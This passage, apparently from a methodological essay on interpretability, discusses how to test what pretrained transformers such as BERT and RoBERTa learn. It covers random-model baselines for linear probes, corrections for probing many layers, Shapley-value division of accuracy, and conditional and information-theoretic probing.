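| | Sentiment | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1,000 sentences from film reviews | 500 sentences of news text |
| Probe's input | Average of a sentence's token vectors | Each token's vector |
| Pretrained BERT against guessing | Every layer much better than random guessing | Accuracy highest in the middle layers |
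| Pretrained BERT against random versions | No layer significantly better | Only the middle layers significantly better |

The experiment used a separate linear probe for each layer and ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine-tenths of the sentences, testing on the rest, and repeating until every sentence had been in a test set.

On sentiment, the comparison with random versions removes the evidence that every layer of BERT had learned something about opinions, which a comparison with guessing would have suggested. But it doesn't show that pretraining taught BERT nothing about sentiment. At a threshold of 0.05, a layer fails the test if five or more of the 100 random versions match it. With 1,000 sentences, a layer with a small real advantage could easily fail, since the sampling error on an accuracy of 75% is about 1.4 points. The later layers' advantage over the random versions increased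 with depth, which is consistent with learned information that the test was too weak to confirm.

The paper's explanation for the tagging results is that much of the part-of-speech information is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers. The results don't mean that the other layers lack this information either.

That explanation suggests that the random versions kept BERT's pretrained embeddings, but the paper never says so. It calls them only "random reinitializations of the model", whereas it states that Pythia's embeddings stayed fixed. The sentiment experiment also reuses the set-up of an earlier demonstration with a "fully randomized" BERT. The tagging experiment could therefore belong in cell A(1, 1, 0) or A(0, 0, 0).

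Other results make it more likely that the embeddings were pretrained, at least for tagging. Ray Choudhury and Kalra found a gap of 31 points between a pretrained BERT and a fully random one, and a gap of 46 points for GPT-2. Those experiments used different data and probes, but a gap even half as large should have been obvious in the outer layers too. If the embeddings were pretrained, the test shows that the learned contextual weights had a detectable benefit for tagging only in the middle layers. If they were random, most layers of a pretrained BERT did no better than a model with no pretraining, which would be much more surprising.

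### Why each model needs its own probe settings

Choosing the probe's settings on the pretrained model and reusing them for the random ones gives the pretrained model an advantage. A common example is regularization, which penalizes large probe weights, often in proportion to their squares, to prevent overfitting. Suppose nouns and verbs differ by 1 along some direction in the pretrained model's vectors, but by only 0.1 in the random model's. To separate them equally well, the random model's probe needs weights ten times as large, which makes a squared penalty 100 times as large. A penalty that suits the pretrained model could therefore stop the probe from using information that the random model contains.

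Rescaling the vectors before training reduces this problem, but the two models may still need different probes. The information in a random model can be spread over many weak directions, and its probe then needs a different balance between fitting the data and keeping the probe's weights small. A hidden layer can also help one model more than the other, as it did in Ray Choudhury and Kalra's dependency-link task.

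The p-value is valid only if the researcher tunes all the models' probes in the same way. If the researcher tries 20 probe settings on the pretrained model and keeps the best, but doesn't do this for the random models, the pretrained model would score highest too often even if pretraining had made no difference. The solution is to run the same search for every model, choosing the probe's size and regularization on validation data and scoring the chosen probe on separate test data.

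All the models should have the same training examples available, but a training set that is large enough for the pretrained model may be too small for the random ones, as Zhang and Bowman's results showed. Testing every model at several training set sizes shows whether an accuracy gap reflects missing information or only information that is harder to learn.

### Testing many layers

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

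Probing every layer creates a smaller version of the same problem. With 12 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Scores from neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure is lower but still above 5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Hosseini and colleagues used it when comparing several models, and *Transformers Are Born Biased* used it when testing token preferences. For 12 layers, the threshold becomes 0.05/12, or 0.0042. Reaching that threshold takes at least 239 random models. With 32 layers, the minimum is 639.

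*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't mention correcting across layers, and with 100 random versions none of BERT's layers could have passed this correction. The tagging result is still credible, because the successful layers are next to each other and other studies also find that part-of-speech accuracy peaks in the middle of BERT. An isolated layer with p = 0.04 would be much weaker evidence.

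Another correction needs fewer random models. It records only the best layer's score for each random model and compares the pretrained model's best layer with those scores. This is one test however many layers there are, so 19 random models are enough to reach a significance level of 0.05. Any other layer of the pretrained model that beats all 19 scores also passes. The test is strict for deep layers when the random models are hybrids that keep the pretrained embeddings, because their best scores may come from early layers, where the embeddings are most intact.

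Adding a random model takes relatively little compute, because it requires running the text through the model once and training new probes, but no pretraining. Extra random models show only how much the random scores vary, though, and there is usually just one pretrained model to compare them with. A claim about pretraining in general would need several models pretrained from different starting weights. The Pythia-160m versions that were meant to have different starting weights don't meet this requirement, because their step-1 checkpoints show that they all started from the same ones.

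## Can accuracy be divided among the parts?

Even with fair probes and many random draws, the scores in the grid don't show how to divide the intact model's accuracy among its parts. A small example shows why. These are invented scores for a tagging probe on one layer, with a pretrained positional encoding throughout:

| | Random contextual weights | Pretrained contextual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random embeddings | A(0, 1, 0) = 60% | A(0, 1, 1) = 62% |
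| Pretrained embeddings | A(1, 1, 0) = 80% | A(1, 1, 1) = 92% |

Pretraining both the embeddings and the contextual weights adds 32 points over leaving both random. How much each part contributes depends on which one a researcher restores first. Restoring the contextual weights first adds 2 points, and then restoring the embeddings adds 30. In the opposite order, the embeddings add 20 points and the contextual weights add 12.

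The order matters because of the interaction, the amount by which the joint effect of the two parts differs from the sum of their separate effects:

A(1, 1, 1) − A(1, 1, 0) − A(0, 1, 1) + A(0, 1, 0) = 92 − 80 − 62 + 60 = 10 points.

A positive interaction means that the parts raise accuracy by more together than the sum of their separate gains. The mismatch between pretrained layers and random embeddings can produce one. A negative interaction suggests that the parts provide some of the same information. For example, both the embedding of "encyclopedia" and the words around it may show that it is a noun. If either part alone raised accuracy from 60% to 80% and both together raised it only to 85%, the interaction would be −15 points. Whichever part was added first would add 20 points, and the other would add 5.

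### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley value deals with this by averaging each part's contribution over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. In the example, the embeddings get (20 + 30)/2 = 25 points and the contextual weights get (2 + 12)/2 = 7, which add up to the full 32.

With two parts, this is the same as splitting the interaction equally. The contextual weights get the 2 points they add when the other part is random, plus half of the 10-point interaction. The calculation doesn't divide the 60% accuracy the probe reaches when both parts are random.

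The interaction could be an artefact of measuring accuracy in percentage points. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a gain of 12 points may be harder to achieve from 80% than from 60%. One way to check is to convert each accuracy p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper limit:

| Model | Accuracy | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts random | 60% | 0.41 |
| Only contextual weights pretrained | 62% | 0.49 |
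| Only embeddings pretrained | 80% | 1.39 |
| Both parts pretrained | 92% | 2.44 |

On the log-odds scale, the interaction is still positive, at about 0.97. The intact model scores 92%, but it would score about 81% if there were no interaction in log-odds, and 82% if there were none in percentage points.

The shares depend on the scale, however. The contextual weights get 22% of the improvement in percentage points but 28% in log-odds. The sign of an interaction can also change. If each part alone reached 80% and both together reached 95%, the interaction would be −5 percentage points but +0.58 in log-odds. Voita and Titov argue for using codelength instead of accuracy, which could give yet another division.

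### Three parts and six orders

To include the positional encoding as a third part, a researcher needs all eight cells. Suppose that the four cells above stay the same and the four with random positions are A(0, 0, 0) = 60%, A(1, 0, 0) = 80%, A(0, 0, 1) = 60% and A(1, 0, 1) = 84%. There are now six orders in which to restore the parts:

| Order | Embeddings add | Positional encoding adds | Contextual weights add |
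|---|---|---|---|
| E, P, C | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| E, C, P | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| P, E, C | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| P, C, E | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| C, E, P | 24 | 8 | 0 |
| C, P, E | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 24 | 3 | 5 |

The general formula for the share of part i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [A(S and i) − A(S)],

where n is the number of parts and A(S) is the accuracy when only the parts in the set S are pretrained. The sum covers every set S that leaves out part i, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. For the contextual weights, it becomes

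φ_C = ⅓[A(0, 0, 1) − A(0, 0, 0)] + ⅙[A(1, 0, 1) − A(1, 0, 0)] + ⅙[A(0, 1, 1) − A(0, 1, 0)] + ⅓[A(1, 1, 1) − A(1, 1, 0)].

The total is still 32 points, but the contextual weights now get 5 of them instead of 7. The layers haven't changed, but the position vectors, which were previously treated as fixed, now get a share of the improvement that depends on them. The interaction between embeddings and contextual weights is 10 points with pretrained position vectors and 4 with random ones.

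The shares therefore depend on how the researcher divides the model into parts. Treating each of 12 contextual layers as a separate part would change the shares again, and a full calculation would need 2¹⁴ (16,384) different models.

### Should the shares be averaged?

Averaging has advantages. The shares always add up to the total improvement, a part that never changes the score gets nothing, and two parts with identical effects get equal shares. In the example with redundant information, each part gets 12.5 points, whereas any single order gives one part 20 and the other 5.

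The main objection is that the average includes models affected by the mismatch problem. In the formula for φ_C, only the last difference, which has a weight of one third, compares models whose pretrained layers receive the input they were trained on.

The mismatch also inflates the embeddings' share. Restoring the embeddings last adds 30 points in the example, but some of that gain may come from giving the contextual layers the kind of input they were trained on rather than from information stored in the embeddings.

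In the morphology experiment by Acs and colleagues, multilingual BERT averaged 90.4% when intact, 73.5% with random contextual layers and 67.0% with everything random. If the embedding layer counts as one part, the only missing result is for a model with random embeddings and pretrained contextual layers, and the division can depend heavily on that result. If that model scored 67.0%, the embeddings would get 14.95 of the 23.4 points between the intact and fully random models, and the contextual weights would get 8.45. If it scored 80.0%, the embeddings would get 8.45 and the contextual weights 14.95.

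The alternative is to report only the accuracy that the contextual weights add when the embeddings and positional encoding are kept, A(1, 1, 1) − A(1, 1, 0). This difference is 12 points in the invented example and 16.9 points for multilingual BERT, and calculating it doesn't require a mismatched model.

But this method always puts the embeddings first, so it credits them with any information that both parts could have provided. In the redundant example, the contextual weights would get only 5 points, although they could have added 20 without the pretrained embeddings. When the interaction is positive, the contextual weights get all of it, even though it also depends on the embeddings.

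The increment over kept embeddings is still the better measure for claims about what the contextual layers learned, because its bias towards the embeddings is easy to state, while the effect of mismatched models on a Shapley share is hard to estimate. The Shapley value can be a useful summary if the researcher also publishes the individual accuracies used to calculate it, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge each part stores.

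More data can't settle which division is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, which better statistics can reduce, from non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit the observations equally well. More random draws would make the cell scores more precise, but they wouldn't show which part should get credit for the 10-point interaction.

### The gain over a word without its context

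Two other methods avoid hybrid models by comparing probes on the intact model with probes on context-independent vectors. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues begin with mutual information, which is how much knowing a vector R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about a label before seeing the vector, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Pimentel and colleagues then apply a control function c, which identifies the word that R represents and replaces R with a fixed vector for that word. "Walk" therefore gets the same vector in "They walk home" and "Their walk home". The gain is the information that this replacement loses:

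G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

To estimate it, they trained one probe on multilingual BERT's vectors and another on the fixed word vectors, and subtracted their average errors in bits (their cross-entropies). They trained 50 versions of each probe and kept the one that did best on validation data. They used two kinds of fixed vectors: fastText vectors, which are pretrained on text, and vectors that start out random and learn only from the probing task. These are the estimated gains in bits for five of their 11 languages:

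| Language | Part of speech, over fastText | Part of speech, over task-trained vectors | Dependency labels, over fastText | Dependency labels, over task-trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Korean | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
| Czech | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Turkish | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Tamil | −0.11 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.27 |

How BERT compares with word vectors depends heavily on which vectors are used. For Turkish part-of-speech tagging, BERT appears worse than fastText but much better than the task-trained vectors. The task-trained vectors don't help with words missing from the probe's training data, so BERT's gain over them includes lexical knowledge from pretraining as well as the benefit of context.

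The true gain can't be negative, because c(R) is calculated from R and so can't contain more information than R. Yet the estimated part-of-speech gain over fastText was negative in six of the 11 languages. A probe's cross-entropy equals the true uncertainty plus an error that measures how far its predictions are from the best possible ones. If the probe on BERT's vectors has the larger error, the estimated gain is too low. Zhu and Rudzicz point out in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) that the estimate is accurate when both probes fit about equally well. A similar fit can be hard to achieve, because one probe receives a word's identity directly and the other has to extract it from a contextual vector.

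Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes only a little more about syntax than fastText does, with a gain of at most 12% on dependency labels. That percentage is a share of the total uncertainty about a label, and knowing the word removes most of that uncertainty. For English part-of-speech tags, the gain is 4.4% by this measure, but fastText leaves only 0.39 bits of uncertainty per tag, and BERT reduces this by 41%, to 0.23. For English dependency labels, BERT removes 55% of the uncertainty that fastText leaves.

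Pimentel and colleagues themselves raise a more basic objection. With a perfect probe, the gain would be the information that the sentence provides about a tag beyond what the word provides, which depends on the language rather than on BERT. Any model that gave every word in every sentence a unique vector would have the same gain. A BERT with random contextual weights almost certainly does this. The exact gain would then be the same in cells A(1, 1, 1) and A(1, 1, 0), so it couldn't show what the contextual layers had learned.

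The estimated gains can differ between these cells, but only because real probes can use one set of vectors more easily. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future work define ease of extraction more carefully, but they don't attempt to do so themselves.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, make ease of extraction part of the definition. They illustrate the problem with encryption. An encrypted document and its decrypted version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but the decrypted version is much more useful to a reader without the key. They therefore measure only the information that a chosen family of probes, V, can use. The remaining uncertainty about a property Y, given a vector R, is

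H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average value of −log f[R](Y) over all probes f in V,

where f[R](Y) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. With V restricted to linear probes, a model can create usable information by making a property linearly readable. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) adopts this view of probing, with the probe's architecture defining V.

Their second change concerns the baseline. Subtracting a layer-0 probe's accuracy from a later layer's penalizes the later layer for losing information that layer 0 already had. Suppose 90 of 100 words have only one possible tag and the other ten are ambiguous. A probe on layer 0 labels the 90 correctly and guesses five of the other ten correctly, so it scores 95%. A later layer stores only the tags of the ten ambiguous words. A probe on it labels those ten correctly and guesses 18 of the other 90 correctly,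 so it scores 28%. Subtraction gives −67 percentage points, even though the later layer contains exactly the information that layer 0 lacks.

Conditional probing gives the probe both vectors. If B is the baseline vector and R is the vector under study, the result is

performance of a probe on [B; R] − performance of a probe on [B; 0],

where the semicolon joins two vectors and 0 is a vector of zeros. In the example, the first probe can score 100%, so the conditional gain is 5 points. Measured in bits, the gain is

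I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

In theory it can't be negative if the probe can ignore R. A linear probe can do this by giving R zero weight, but a probe with a random, frozen first layer can't, because that layer mixes R with B.

Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes on ELMo and RoBERTa, with layer 0 as the baseline. The RoBERTa gains below, in bits, follow from their published results for layer 4 and the last layer:

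| Property | Layer 4, simple difference | Layer 12, simple difference | Layer 4, conditional | Layer 12, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Dependency labels | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Entities | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.098 | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.076 |

Between layers 4 and 12, part-of-speech information declines by 20% when measured by the simple difference, but by only 3% when measured by the conditional gain. Layer 12 mostly loses information that was already in layer 0, while the part-of-speech information that came from context remains readable. Similarly, the gap between ELMo's two LSTM layers is 0.04 bits by the simple difference and 0.02 by conditional probing. For part of speech, these results support Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that differences in how easily a probe can identify words might distort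 comparisons between layers. For entities and sentiment, Hewitt and colleagues found that conditioning did not change the trends across layers.

The conditional gain should never be smaller than the simple difference, because adding layer 0 to a probe's input can't remove information. For sentiment at layer 4, it is 0.008 bits smaller, which must be due to error in fitting or testing the probes. A gap of a few thousandths of a bit between layers is therefore weak evidence that the layers differ.

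In Pimentel and colleagues' theory, conditioning and subtracting give the same gain because R contains everything in c(R). Hewitt and colleagues point out that this fails when probes are limited. A linear probe may be unable to recover a word's identity from R, so it matters whether the probe also receives B.

### What conditional probing leaves open

A positive conditional gain doesn't show that the contextual layers learned anything, because adding an untrained layer's vector to layer 0 could help a probe too. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test random contextual layers. The simplest remedy is to compare the pretrained model's conditional gain with that of the A(1, 1, 0) hybrid.

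Another option is to use the random layer's output as the baseline and measure how much accuracy the pretrained layer's output adds. But a second random layer might also add accuracy, because it mixes the words differently and could reveal neighbours that the first one obscured. The pretrained layer therefore needs to add more than a second random layer does.

Conditional probing also doesn't divide accuracy into shares. Like the increment over kept embeddings, it credits the baseline with everything the two vectors share. The researcher also has to decide what belongs in the baseline. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023), one parsing probe received the joined vectors of a word and its two neighbours. The paper notes that a good baseline is hard to find, since this input contains context even at layer 0.

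Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, raises a different objection, that a gain has no fixed meaning without knowing how large it could have been. He compares a probe's R² with two reference points. The floor is the best R² possible from a restricted set of inputs, and the ceiling is the best possible from the full input. The normalized score is

U = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Griffiths and Musolesi's emergence score has the same form. It uses random blocks as the floor and a fine-tuned model as the ceiling, whereas Garg takes both limits from the input data.

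He tested this on small transformers that combined the results of several simulated scientific studies. To weight the studies correctly, the model had to infer how much their true effects varied. The probe predicted the logarithm of the studies' total precision, and the floor used only each study's reported sampling variance. In new data, differences between the studies mattered less than sampling error:

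| | Original data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Normalized score | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Conditional gain (linear probes) | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The conditional gain fell by almost half, but the new data also contained less information about the target, and the model captured a similar share of what was available. Garg concludes that the model's internal vectors hadn't become less informative.

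The objection applies mainly to comparisons between datasets. Within one dataset, all layers have the same floor and ceiling, so normalizing can't change how they rank. Garg could calculate the exact limits because he generated the data himself. For natural language, a researcher has to estimate the ceiling with another trained model, and an estimate that is too low makes the normalized score too high.

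Garg recommends choosing the baseline to fit the scientific question before seeing the probe's scores. When no single baseline is obviously right, Garg recommends using a series, each with more information than the last. For part-of-speech tagging, these could use the word alone, the word and its position, and the word with its position and neighbours. Comparing the probe's gains over them would show how much the conclusion depends on what the researcher treats as already explained.

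### Which scores support which claim

Most claims about a probe need only two or three scores. In the table below, "layer 0" means a probe on the intact model's embeddings, including position vectors if the model adds them there. All other scores come from the layer under study. If a comparison involves a random model, the Monte Carlo test can show whether the difference exceeds the variation between draws.

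| Claim | Smallest set of scores |
|---|---|
| The probe can read the property from this layer | A(1, 1, 1), chance, and what the probe could reach by itself |
| Pretraining made the property easier to read | A(1, 1, 1) and A(0, 0, 0) |
| Pretrained embeddings hold more than word identity | Layer 0, and layer 0 with random embeddings |
| Untrained contextual layers help the probe | A(1, 1, 0) and layer 0 |
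| Learned contextual weights do better than random ones | A(1, 1, 1) and A(1, 1, 0) |
| The learned contextual layers compute the property | A(1, 1, 1), A(1, 1, 0) and layer 0 |
| The layer adds usable information to the embeddings | Layer 0, and layer 0 joined with the layer under study |
| Learned contextual weights help even without their own embeddings | A(0, 1, 1) and A(0, 1, 0) |
| The learned position vectors help this model | A(1, 1, 1) and A(1, 0, 1) |
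| Embeddings and contextual weights interact | A(1, 1, 1), A(1, 1, 0), A(0, 1, 1) and A(0, 1, 0) |
| A given share of the improvement comes from each of the three parts | All eight cells, a scale, and a rule for dividing the interactions |
| The model uses the property to produce its output | No set of cells is enough; the researcher has to change the vectors and measure the output |
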